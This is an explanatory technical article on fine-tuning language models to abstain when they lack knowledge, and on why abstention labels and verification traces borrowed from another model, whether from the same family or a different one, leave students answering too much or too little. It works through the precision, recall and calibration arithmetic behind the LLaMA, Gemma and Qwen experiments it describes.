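# Transfer of Uncertainty and Abstention Between Language Model Families

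## What it means to teach a model to abstain

A large language model is a program that continues text. When the text is a question, the continuation is usually an answer, whether or not the model learned the relevant fact in training. Researchers call a fluent but false answer a hallucination. A model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge, for example by saying "I don't know". Many models hardly ever abstain by default. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) gave trivia questions to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, which declined to answer fewer than 1% of them and got about 41% wrong.

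Further training can change that. Suppose a developer has a dataset that taught one model to abstain, made up of several thousand questions, some with an answer filled in and some with "I don't know". The developer now wants to use it to train a different model, which may be smaller, newer or from another company. Training will appear to work, because any model can train on any text. But the new model may answer questions it should have declined, and the developer could easily miss this because a confident wrong answer looks just like a confident right one.

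Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a relatively small set of examples, which makes similar outputs more likely. The model that generates the examples is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student, though one model can be both. An example may be a question and a reply, or it may be a trace, which is a written sequence of steps such as a first answer, a check of that answer, and a decision to stand by it or decline. A model family, such as Google's Gemma-2 or Alibaba's Qwen2.5, is one developer's line of models with the same architecture, the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens, the units a model processes), and similar training. Training data is self-generated if the student made it, within-family if another model of the same family did, and cross-family if it came from elsewhere.

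"Knowledge" also needs a working definition. Most developers don't disclose their training data, and a model may fail to produce a fact that was in it. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a behavioural proxy, counting a model as knowing the answer to a question if it answers correctly. This is crude, but nearly everyone in this literature does something similar.

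### Abstention and safety refusal

A model can also decline because its developer judges the request harmful. This is a safety refusal, and it can look identical to abstention. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses "abstention" for both and lists three grounds for declining: nobody could answer the query as it stands, the model isn't confident enough in its answer, or answering would go against human values. Here, "abstention" refers only to the second.

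Refusal and abstention need separate names because they depend on different boundaries. Humans commonly draw the boundary between harmful and harmless, as Yang and colleagues point out, whereas the boundary between known and unknown depends on the model. A request for help hacking voting machines is harmful whichever model receives it, so a training example that pairs it with a refusal is correct for every student model. But the right reply to "Who won Super Bowl XX?" is "the Chicago Bears" for a model that has learned the fact and "I don't know" for one that hasn't.

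Sharing safety data between models also takes some effort. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta tracks how often a model's response breaks the safety policy and how often it refuses a harmless prompt (one borderline example is a question about stealing the spotlight from a friend). The 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety examples than the 70-billion-parameter ones to reach comparable safety, but the labels were correct for both sizes.

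### The recipe

The standard way to build abstention data is short enough to write out in full. Altinisik and colleagues give it as an algorithm under the name "knowledge probing", and credit it to the Llama 3 paper:

1. Take a set of factual questions with reference answers.
2. Put each question to the model and record its answer.
3. Grade that answer against the reference.
4. If the answer is right, keep it. If it is wrong, replace it with "I don't know".
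5. Fine-tune the same model on the resulting pairs.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had published a similar method, *R-Tuning*, the year before. They ran three models from the LLaMA family once over the training questions and sorted the questions into a certain set, where the model's answer matched the reference, and an uncertain set, where it didn't. Their main version differs from the list above because it keeps the reference answer for every question and appends "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A variant, R-Tuning-R, replaces the answers in the uncertain set with one of 16 expressions of uncertainty, such as "It is impossible to know."

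The fine-tuning step uses the standard loss. For each token of the reply, training computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to that token, given everything before it. The loss is the average over the reply, excluding the question's tokens, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it. A token with probability 0.5 contributes about 0.7 and a token with probability 0.05 contributes about 3.0, so the largest losses come from replies that the model would not have produced by itself. For most models, "I don't know" is one such reply. So is a correct answer that the model didn't have, and the main version of R-Tuning trains on many of these, each with a warning attached. This may make hallucination more likely. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on material absent from pre-training, the long first phase when a model learns most of its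 facts, had that effect.

Still, the method works when teacher and student are the same model. On ParaRel, a dataset of factual questions, LLaMA-13B answered everything and got 41.5% right before R-Tuning-R. Afterward, it answered 44% of the questions and got 87.1% of those right.

A single answer is a noisy test of whether a model knows something, since the model can guess right by luck or miss a question it usually gets right. Yang and colleagues sample ten answers and call a question known if the share of correct ones reaches a chosen threshold. R-Tuning-U, a version from Zhang and colleagues, sorts questions without reference answers. It samples ten answers and computes their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. Entropy is zero if all ten agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers. The method then adds the label "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with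 the most scattered answers.

All of these variants query the model that is about to be trained, so a different model, even one from the same family, would have produced different labels. Altinisik and colleagues report that on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, Gemma-2-2B answered 40.8% wrongly and the larger Gemma-2-9B 22.0%. On questions of that difficulty, knowledge probing would label roughly 41% "I don't know" for the smaller model and 22% for the larger one.

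Some of the labelling must carry over from one model to another, because some questions are hard for every model. Zhang and colleagues provide a little evidence of this, although they collected it for another purpose. They took the questions that their LLaMA models had sorted into certain and uncertain, put them to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, and measured the entropy of its answers, or how scattered they were. For LLaMA-13B's ParaRel questions, the average entropy was 0.44 on the certain set and 0.74 on the uncertain set, so facts that were obscure to LLaMA tended to be obscure to GPT-3.5 as well. But the pattern was reversed for the smallest model on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset (0.41 on the certain set, 0.22 on the uncertain one). Labels borrowed from another model should therefore be better than random ones and worse than the student's own, but these averages don't show by how much.

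Zhang and colleagues also call abstention a "meta-skill", because models trained on five tasks did better on a sixth. Only the task changed, and the labels always came from the model being trained, so this result is not evidence of transfer between models. Wen and colleagues report a contrary finding by Feng and colleagues, whose abstention-tuned models generalised poorly across domains and across models.

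### Four outcomes, two scores

Asking the model the same test questions before and after training helps check whether the training worked. If each answer is graded only as right or wrong, every question has one of four outcomes: right both times, wrong both times, right then wrong, or wrong then right.

| | Untrained model had it right | Untrained model had it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model answers | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
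| Trained model abstains | Needless abstention | Proper abstention |

(A few questions won't fit, because fine-tuning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse.) Two scores follow from the boxes:

- Precision = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + wrong answers)
- Recall = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + needless abstentions)

Precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct. Recall is the share of questions the model answered correctly before abstention training that it still answers afterward. Recall is harder to measure. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) points out that it can't be calculated without knowing how many of the declined questions the model could have answered. Altinisik and colleagues use the model's earlier answers to estimate this, counting an abstention as needless if the model got the question right before the training. This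 rule counts lucky guesses as knowledge, so the measure is imperfect, but it allows a fair comparison between different ways of training the same model.

Suppose the untrained model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. Student A never abstains, so it also gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Its precision is 60 ÷ 100, or 60%, and its recall is 60 ÷ (60 + 0), or 100%. This perfect recall isn't evidence that A learned anything, because a model that never abstains can't abstain needlessly. Student B declines 9 of the 60 questions the untrained model gets right and 30 of the 40 it gets wrong, which leaves 51 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. B's precision is 51 ÷ 61, about 84%, and its recall is 51 ÷ (51 + 9), or 85%.

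Real models trained on their own labels resemble B. After knowledge probing, Gemma-2-2B had 78.0% precision (up from 58.9%) and 78.9% recall. For LLaMA-13B, the untrained model gets 78.5% right on the questions that the R-Tuning-R model still answers, which gives an estimated recall of about 83%. Training on another model's data can produce a result much closer to A. When Altinisik and colleagues swapped traces between Gemma and Qwen models, one student had 100% recall and 69.2% precision.

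Precision and recall are usually combined into F1, their harmonic mean, but F1 can be rather misleading for abstention. The untrained Gemma-2-9B has a precision of 77.8%. Altinisik and colleagues don't report its recall, but if we assume 100% because the model hardly ever abstains, its F1 is 87.5%. After knowledge probing, the same model gives 6.9 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of 22.0, yet its F1 falls slightly, to 86.4%. The honesty score of Yang and colleagues is a better measure here. It averages the share of unknown questions that the model declines with the share of known questions that it doesn't decline, which gives student A 50% and student B 80%.

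### Confidence

A model either answers or abstains, but its confidence comes in degrees. That confidence may be a percentage stated in the reply, a probability computed inside the model, or the agreement among repeated samples. Wen and colleagues describe many abstention methods that estimate this confidence and decline to answer when it falls below a threshold. These methods work only if answers with higher confidence are more likely to be correct.

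Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right. If a model attaches 80% confidence to ten answers and eight are correct, it is calibrated on those ten. If five are correct, it is overconfident by 30 points. (Overconfidence can also show in the decision itself, when a model answers where it should have abstained.)

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into a single number. It groups answers by similar confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and 45 are right (75%), the gap is 15 points. If it gives another 40 answers at 60% confidence and 22 are right (55%), the gap is 5 points. The ECE for all 100 answers is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Lower is better. Zhang and colleagues found lower ECE with R-Tuning-U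 than with ordinary fine-tuning in all twelve comparisons they ran. The largest reduction was from 0.255 to 0.018, and the smallest was from 0.246 to 0.212.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful for abstaining. A model that is right half the time and gives every answer 50% confidence has an ECE of zero, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two correct answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four correct-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The model with 50% confidence in everything has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance.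 A model with 99% confidence in its right answers and 98% in its wrong ones has a perfect AUROC, but its ECE is high if it is often wrong.

### Two explanations for overconfident students

To explain why abstention data from another family would leave a student answering too much, Altinisik and colleagues hypothesise that each family has its own internal representation of uncertainty, a pattern of activity that accompanies answers likely to be wrong. Training data from a Gemma model would then fit Gemma's pattern, and a Qwen student would not learn to associate "I don't know" with its own pattern.

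The rival explanation is knowledge mismatch. The labels reflect what the teacher has learned, so where the teacher has learned more than the student, training on them teaches the student to answer questions it can't answer correctly. If this is the full explanation, two models with identical internal representations would still need separate labels if they had learned different facts, and two models from different families could share labels if they had learned the same facts.

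## "I don't know" labels from a larger LLaMA given to a smaller one

The simplest way to test labels from another model is to train the same student twice, once on its own labels and once on labels from a teacher model with more knowledge. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, did this with two sizes of LLaMA, a model family Meta released in early 2023. These models are several generations old, so their error rates aren't a guide to those of current models. But because the teacher and student belong to the same family, the result is hard to attribute to differences in how families represent uncertainty.

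### The experiment

The student was LLaMA 7B, with 7 billion parameters, and the teacher was LLaMA 13B. Wee and Baghdadi took their questions from TriviaQA, using 80% for training and holding back 17,524 for testing. Each model labelled the training questions by the usual method, which keeps right answers and replaces wrong ones with "I don't know". An answer was right if it contained any of the answers the dataset accepts, so either "Churchill Downs" or "Kentucky" was correct for the site of a 1988 horse race. Wee and Baghdadi then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each set of labels and counted its replies to the test questions after each of five passes through the training data (epochs).

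After the fifth epoch, the student trained on its own labels gave 426 wrong answers and 6,614 correct ones, and replied "I don't know" 10,484 times. When trained on the 13B labels, it gave 1,134 wrong answers and 7,475 correct ones, and replied "I don't know" 8,915 times. The table shows the results for all five epochs, with precision calculated from the counts.

| Epoch | Wrong, own labels | Wrong, 13B labels | Correct, own labels | Correct, 13B labels | Precision, own labels | Precision, 13B labels |
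|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 675 | 1,168 | 7,205 | 8,390 | 91.4% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 1,072 | 1,546 | 7,019 | 7,904 | 86.8% | 83.6% |
| 3 | 704 | 1,459 | 7,362 | 7,495 | 91.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 643 | 2,150 | 7,016 | 7,887 | 91.6% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 426 | 1,134 | 6,614 | 7,475 | 93.9% | 86.8% |

The 13B labels raised the number of wrong answers at every epoch. The increase averaged 125%, but this average is unreliable because the increases range from 44% to 234% and the epochs are successive stages of training, not independent repetitions.

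The student with borrowed labels also got more questions right. At epoch 5 it answered 1,569 more questions than the student with its own labels, giving 861 more correct answers and 708 more wrong ones. The extra answers were right about 55% of the time, compared with 94% for the self-labelled student's answers. The student's own labels are better if a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right one does good.

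Wee and Baghdadi note that LLaMA 13B made fewer mistakes when labelling, so its dataset probably contained fewer "I don't know" examples, and they think this is why the student abstained less. It's unclear whether it matters which questions carry the label or only how many do. A student that sees fewer examples of abstention might just abstain less on all kinds of questions. One could test this by giving the student its own labels, with a looser standard for what counts as known so that both datasets had the same share of "I don't know", but Wee and Baghdadi didn't run that control.

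They also tested only one model family, one dataset and one pair of model sizes, citing limited resources. Some of TriviaQA's reference answers are wrong or incomplete, although that should affect both students about equally.

### Where the idea came from

Concern about knowledge mismatch predates abstention datasets. Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the problem arises in behaviour cloning, where a model is trained to reproduce what a human demonstrator did. If the demonstrator knows more than the model and therefore seldom needs to look anything up, the cloned model will look things up just as seldom, even though it needs to do so more often.

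Gao also explains what happens to the missing information. Let *x* be the demonstrator's action and *h* the fact that the demonstrator knew and the model doesn't. The best imitation the model can manage is to average over the possible facts:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), summed over all possible values of h

Sampling an action from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a fact at random from the model's prior, P(h), and then acting as if that fact had been observed. The model therefore acts on a guess with the demonstrator's confidence. If the demonstrator has less knowledge than the model, the model becomes underconfident instead. Both errors can occur in one model, on different subjects. Gao was especially concerned that nothing in the output marks which facts the model guessed.

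John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a talk at Berkeley on April 19, 2023 (date from Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compared a pre-trained model to a graph of facts and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. Training the model to answer "Sci-Fi" when the graph already contains the genre of Star Wars teaches it to report what it knows, but training it to answer "Solo" when the graph lacks the title of the Han Solo spin-off teaches it to answer without knowing. Schulman saw the same problem in training small models on ChatGPT's output and predicted that they would hallucinate more.

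Goldberg (2023) set out the argument the same month in the post *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. He argues that when a training answer is new to the model, the model may memorise that one question-answer pair, which is harmless but not very useful, or it may generalise from the example and learn to make things up. He adds that a model trained on GPT's outputs might also learn to abstain on questions it could have answered, wherever GPT lacked the fact.

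Schulman and Goldberg both concluded that imitation wasn't enough and that models needed reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. Confident guessing then tends to score badly. This training also tests the model's own knowledge, so there is no demonstrator whose knowledge could differ from the model's.

Wee and Baghdadi borrow the picture of the graph to state their hypothesis, and their result matches what Schulman's prediction would imply for abstention labels. But the argument assumes that training on a fact the student lacks changes how the student handles *other* questions, which can't be tested with their counts.

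### Training on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested that step on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They first sorted questions by whether the model could answer them. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten prompts with different worked examples, and called the fact unknown if all the answers were wrong. Then they built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, labelling every example with its correct answer.

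The effect depended on how long they trained. PaLM fitted the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped at the best validation score, after 5 to 10 epochs, it made almost no difference whether the unknown facts had been in the training set. After 50 epochs, by which point the model had fitted everything, the unknown facts had done clear damage. A regression across all the training sets and epochs gave, in percentage points:

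test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples fitted ÷ size of training set) − 8.3 × (unknown examples fitted ÷ size of training set)

If half the training set consists of unknown facts, fitting them all lowers accuracy by about 4 points. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the questions PaLM originally knew best was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 epochs.

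Performance could also fall on kinds of question that weren't in the training data. A model that learned previously unknown answers to "Where is this place located?" could do worse on "Who founded this company?" Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman had argued.

They then replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know" in a training set that was half known and half unknown. Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer was 61.8% both with early stopping and after 50 epochs. With the true answers as labels, it had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%. But with early stopping the relabelled model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43.0% for the model that answered everything.

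When a student is trained on borrowed labels, the unknown facts are the answers that the teacher knew and the student didn't. In the LLaMA experiment, something faster than the slow fitting of these facts probably also contributed to the harm. Slow fitting alone should cause little harm at first and more later. The borrowed labels added 493 wrong answers after one epoch, then 474, 755, 1,507 and 708. The later numbers are larger on average, but 493 extra errors after one epoch is a lot for a process that takes dozens of epochs in PaLM.

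Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) offer a likely explanation in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that a model can lower its training loss on unfamiliar questions without learning any of the answers, by learning what sort of reply such questions get. They call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as the single distribution over replies that minimises the total loss on all the unfamiliar training examples. With the standard loss, that distribution is the frequency of each reply among those examples. They hypothesise that the model falls back on the blind guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

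They tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with options A to D. In one version of the training data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved toward the same split, while on familiar ones it still favoured the correct option.

Kang and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment includes something close to the control missing from the LLaMA study. They trained one model only on true answers, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. They trained a second to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more as the test questions became less familiar. A third trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, placed without regard to familiarity, and it abstained no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Since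 the number of labels was equal, the difference must come from which questions had them. A teacher's labels should fall somewhere between the well-placed ones and the random ones.

The same paper also compares self-generated with cross-family data for training reward models, which score texts so that another model can learn from the scores by reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models from Llama 2 7B, one on texts that Llama 2 7B had written and the other on texts that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written for the same prompts. An automated fact-checker supplied the target scores for both, adding 2 for each true fact and subtracting 3 for each false one. The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts badly overestimated the scores of unfamiliar material. Kang and colleagues suggest that such data can contain highly scored claims that the reward model cannot verify, so it learns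 to score unfamiliar claims highly in general.

The same pattern appeared in the models trained on the scores. In biographies, 53% of the stated facts were true with the GPT-3.5-trained reward model and 64% with the self-trained one. In plot summaries, the figures were 54% and 80%. GPT-3.5 differs from Llama 2 in both knowledge and family, so the comparison doesn't distinguish between the two explanations of overconfidence.

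More recent work disputes part of Schulman's account. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original damage in newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. When they trained the models on a mixture of known and unknown facts, accuracy on other facts the models had reliably known fell by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts.

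Kaplan and colleagues then asked why this happens. They reasoned that if the model is learning a habit of guessing, any unknown fact should do the same harm. To test this, they invented places and assigned each one to a country. Some names were spliced from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented places, accuracy on real ones dropped by 39 points when the names looked real, but by no more than 4 points when they were identifiers. Partly scrambled names caused drops between the two. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference, in which storing a fact about Bergadena disturbs what the model has stored about Milan.

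This is good evidence about why models forget, but weaker evidence about abstention. Every training example included an answer, and every test question was one the model could answer beforehand, so the experiment didn't measure how the model responds to questions it can't answer. It also doesn't rule out a narrower habit of guessing. Random identifiers look nothing like city names, so a model could learn to guess on identifiers without changing how it treats real names.

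Training on another model's answers can therefore teach the student to answer unfamiliar questions, which may take only one epoch, and make it forget facts it already knew, which takes longer. Kaplan and colleagues cut the forgetting from 15 points to about 2 by penalising the model when its outputs drifted from those of an earlier snapshot. But there is no obvious reason for this penalty to correct a label that tells the student to answer when it should abstain.

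### The arithmetic of mismatched labels

The blind-guess account lets us estimate roughly when borrowed labels should fail. In an invented example with 1,000 training questions, the student knows 500, the teacher knows 700, and both know 420.

| | Teacher knows it, so the label is an answer | Teacher doesn't, so the label is "I don't know" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student knows it | 420 | 80 | 500 |
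| Student doesn't know it | 280 | 220 | 500 |

If the student can tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, but can't tell which of the unfamiliar ones the teacher knew, it may never abstain. Of the 500 unfamiliar questions, 280 (56%) are labelled with an answer and 220 (44%) with "I don't know", so a student that picks the more likely kind of reply answers all 500. It also answers the 500 familiar questions, 84% of which are labelled with an answer. If its guesses on the unfamiliar questions are always wrong, its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%, the same as before training, even though 300 of the 1,000 training examples were labelled "I don't know".

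Now suppose the teacher knows everything the student knows. The student still knows the answers to 500 questions and the teacher to 700, so only the teacher knows 200 and neither knows the other 300. Among the 500 questions the student doesn't know, 40% of the labels are answers and 60% are "I don't know". Abstaining is now the more likely reply, so the student declines all 500. It answers every question it knows, because those labels are all answers. Precision and recall are both 100%.

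Neither model knows any more or less than before, and only the overlap has changed. The share of the student's unfamiliar questions that carry an answer is

(teacher's known − known to both) ÷ (all questions − student's known)

which is (700 − 420) ÷ (1,000 − 500) = 0.56 in the first case and (700 − 500) ÷ (1,000 − 500) = 0.40 in the second. With these totals, the student learns to abstain if the overlap is above 450 and doesn't if it is below. The teacher's size enters the formula only after subtracting what the student also knows, because an answer to a question the student can answer does no harm.

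A smaller teacher can therefore be worse than a larger one. Suppose a teacher knows 560 of the questions and overlaps with the student only by chance, on 280 of them. That leaves 280 questions that only the teacher knows, and the student again answers everything. The teacher that knew 700 questions, including everything the student knew, did not cause this problem. But a teacher that knew more than 750 would fail even if it knew everything the student knew.

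Real students won't switch so abruptly, so more overlap will improve precision and recall gradually. In the first case, a student that reproduces the label frequencies answers 420 of its familiar questions and 280 of its unfamiliar ones, for a precision of 60% and a recall of 84%. In the second case, it answers 500 and 200, which raises precision to 71% and recall to 100%.

The sums also count all answers as one reply. But a language model writes token by token, and the 56% is spread over many answers that begin differently, while "I don't know" always begins the same way. A model that always picks the most likely next token may therefore abstain even when most of the labels are answers. This could partly explain why LLaMA 7B still declined about half of the test questions after training on the 13B labels.

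Familiarity is also a matter of degree. The student often half knows the facts that only the teacher knows, and labels for these would lower the confidence at which it answers. That would fit the LLaMA counts, where about 55% of the extra answers were right, since blind guessing would have added hardly any correct answers. Confidence was also a matter of degree in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which trained a model on biographies of invented people and tested it on others who weren't in the training data. The model became overconfident about the unseen people during training, but it was still less confident about them than about the people it had learned.

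A developer can estimate the four numbers in the table by asking both models a few hundred questions. But extending the same procedure to the whole dataset would let the developer label it using the student's own answers, making the teacher unnecessary.

The arithmetic also predicts the opposite failure. If the teacher can answer only 200 questions, all of them familiar to the student, then 60% of the student's familiar questions are labeled "I don't know" and the student abstains on everything. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) saw a milder version of this in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Llama-2-7b-chat on its own labels and on labels from two models of other families, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat. They counted a question as known only if all ten sampled answers were right, and the borrowed datasets contained many "I don't know" labels.

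With its own labels, the student answered 28.6% of the TriviaQA test questions correctly and 6.0% wrongly. It answered 18.4% correctly and 3.3% wrongly with Mistral's labels, and 8.9% correctly and 1.7% wrongly with Baichuan's. Recall, estimated from the needless abstentions that Cheng and colleagues report, fell from about 60% with its own labels to about 40% with Mistral's and 20% with Baichuan's. Precision barely changed, at 83%, 85% and 84%, respectively.

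Labels from another family can make a student abstain too much or too little. Which of these happens is easier to explain by the share of "I don't know" labels than by a difference in internal representations. The flat precision is a sign that the borrowed labels were also poorly matched to what the student didn't know. A student that abstains much more should drop its least reliable answers first, leaving answers that are noticeably more accurate. That didn't happen here, although Cheng and colleagues report only one result for each set of labels.

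## Verification traces swapped between Gemma and Qwen

An "I don't know" label shows only that the teacher got a question wrong, not how a model might catch its own mistakes. A training example that includes a check could be more useful, because the student might learn to run the check on its own answers, regardless of which questions the teacher could answer. Altinisik and colleagues built such verification traces for their method, VeriFY ("Verification for Factual Uncertainty"). They trained Gemma models on Qwen traces and Qwen models on Gemma traces, but the students hardly abstained.

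### How a trace is built

Each trace starts from one of the 87,622 questions in TriviaQA's training set and has six stages:

1. **First answer.** The model answers the question as it normally would.
2. **Verification question.** A larger Google model, Gemma-3-27B, writes another question that probes the first answer.
3. **Verification answer.** The original model answers the verification question without seeing its first answer.
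4. **Revised answer.** The model answers the original question again. It sees the verification question and answer, but still not its first answer.
5. **Consistency judgment.** Gemma-3-27B decides whether the first answer and the revised answer agree.
6. **Reply.** If they agree, the trace ends with the answer. If they don't, it ends with an abstention.

In one of the published examples, the question is who was US president when the first Peanuts cartoon came out. The model first answers Dwight D. Eisenhower. The verification question rephrases this as which leader held office in the year the strip first appeared, and the model answers Harry S. Truman. Its revised answer is also Truman. Because this differs from the first answer, the judgment is "inconsistent", and the model replies that it does not have enough knowledge to answer.

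The model abstains even though it has just produced the correct answer, Truman. Disagreement alone counts as ignorance, and the trace has no step for choosing the better of the two answers.

Rephrasing is one of nine strategies for writing the verification question. For a model's claim that Toronto is the capital of Canada, an inverse question asks which country Toronto is the capital of, and a temporal question asks when and why Canada chose Toronto. The researchers tried each strategy alone and then combined them, adding one at a time. Results stopped improving after four, so they used the best four from then on.

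After training, the student writes the whole trace in one pass, including the verification question and the judgment, and only the reply counts as its answer. This differs slightly from how the researchers made the data, because the student's first answer is in its context when it writes the revised one and is therefore easy to repeat.

### Filtering and masking

Altinisik and colleagues kept only traces in which the first answer was right and the revised answer agreed with it, or the first answer was wrong and the revised answer disagreed. They discarded the rest, including traces in which the model made the same mistake twice. A model that answers "Eisenhower" both times therefore contributes no trace for the Peanuts question, and its training data contains no examples of the errors it makes most consistently.

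The filter also makes the final decision completely predictable from the text, because each trace ends in an abstention if the two answers disagree and in an answer if they agree.

The abstention traces contain false statements, so ordinary fine-tuning on the Peanuts trace would make "Eisenhower" more likely. Masking avoids this by keeping the false statement in the text the model reads but excluding its tokens from the loss. The student can then learn how to respond to a wrong answer without learning to write it.

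To find the wrong stages, the researchers compared the first and revised answers with TriviaQA's reference answer. The verification answers had no reference, so they relied on the consensus of two judge models, Gemma-3-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They then compared three training regimes:

- **No masking** trains on the entire trace.
- **Minimal masking** excludes each wrong answer and trains on everything else.
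- **Span masking** excludes everything up to and including the last wrong answer.

If H = 1 marks a stage with a wrong answer and H = 0 marks any other stage, the loss for minimal masking is

loss = − Σ log P(token | everything before it), summed over all tokens in stages with H = 0

Span masking uses the same sum but starts after the last stage with H = 1. The two regimes treat the Peanuts trace identically because its only wrong answer comes first. But if the revised answer had been "Franklin D. Roosevelt", span masking would have excluded everything through that answer, and the student would have learned only from the judgment and the reply.

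### Results with a model's own traces

The researchers first trained eight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, each on traces containing its own answers. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on TriviaQA, as percentages. The table includes knowledge probing, the standard method for creating "I don't know" labels, and self-consistency, which involves no training. Under self-consistency, the model answers once, samples several more answers, and abstains if fewer than half of them support the first.

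| Method | Correct | Wrong | Needless abstention | Proper abstention | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge probing | 46.6 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 27.8 | 78.0 | 78.9 |
| Self-consistency | 50.0 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 24.9 | 75.2 | 85.3 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 49.3 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 27.4 | 78.9 | 82.9 |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 54.4 | 17.5 | 6.2 | 21.9 | 75.6 | 89.7 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 55.5 | 19.6 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 73.9 | 91.2 |

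Without masking, VeriFY gave as many wrong answers as knowledge probing but 2.7 more correct ones per hundred questions, so writing out the check seems to help. It also seems to help Gemma-2-9B, which gave 6.2 more correct answers and slightly fewer wrong ones.

The benefit of masking is less clear. Compared with knowledge probing, span masking gave Gemma-2-2B 8.9 more correct answers per hundred questions but also 6.4 more wrong ones. Masking is therefore better only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than about 1.4 times the benefit of a right one. Altinisik and colleagues favour masking because it raises F1, but the earlier Gemma-2-9B example showed that F1 can increase when a model answers too much.

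They also suggest that unmasked training reinforces false content, which should produce more wrong answers. But in five of the eight models, unmasked training produced the fewest wrong answers of the three regimes. It produced the most only in the two Llama models and Gemma-3-12B. A simpler explanation is that masking makes many students abstain less often. An unmasked student is trained to write a wrong answer followed by a different one, so it may contradict itself more often and abstain more as a result.

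The behaviour carried over to other sets of questions. After training only on TriviaQA, Gemma-2-9B with span masking had 54.3% precision and 81.9% recall on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Its precision before training was 44.2%. Knowledge probing had higher precision (64.9%) but lower recall (42.4%). Scores on the MMLU benchmark changed by less than two points in every model, so the training did little damage to general knowledge.

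### The swap

For the transfer experiment, Altinisik and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used each model's traces to train the other model in its family and the model of similar size in the other family.

The table gives total abstention, the share of all questions the student declined, whether or not it should have. "Own" means training on self-generated traces with span masking. The paper doesn't specify which masking regime the swap used, but these four models all abstained least with span masking, so this comparison doesn't exaggerate any shortfall.

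| Transfer | Teacher | Student | Abstention, untrained | Abstention, own | Abstention, borrowed | Precision, untrained | Precision, own | Precision, borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-family | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B | 0.7% | 24.9% | 4.1% | 58.9% | 73.9% | 62.6% |
| Cross-family | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | 0.9% | 15.3% | 1.5% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 79.9% |
| Cross-family | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 28.7% | 4.0% | 57.8% | 73.2% | 57.8% |
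| Cross-family | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 28.3% | 0.3% | 67.6% | 85.3% | 69.2% |
| Within-family | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 28.3% | 24.7% | 67.6% | 85.3% | 82.2% |
| Within-family | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 0.9% | 15.3% | 16.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 85.6% |
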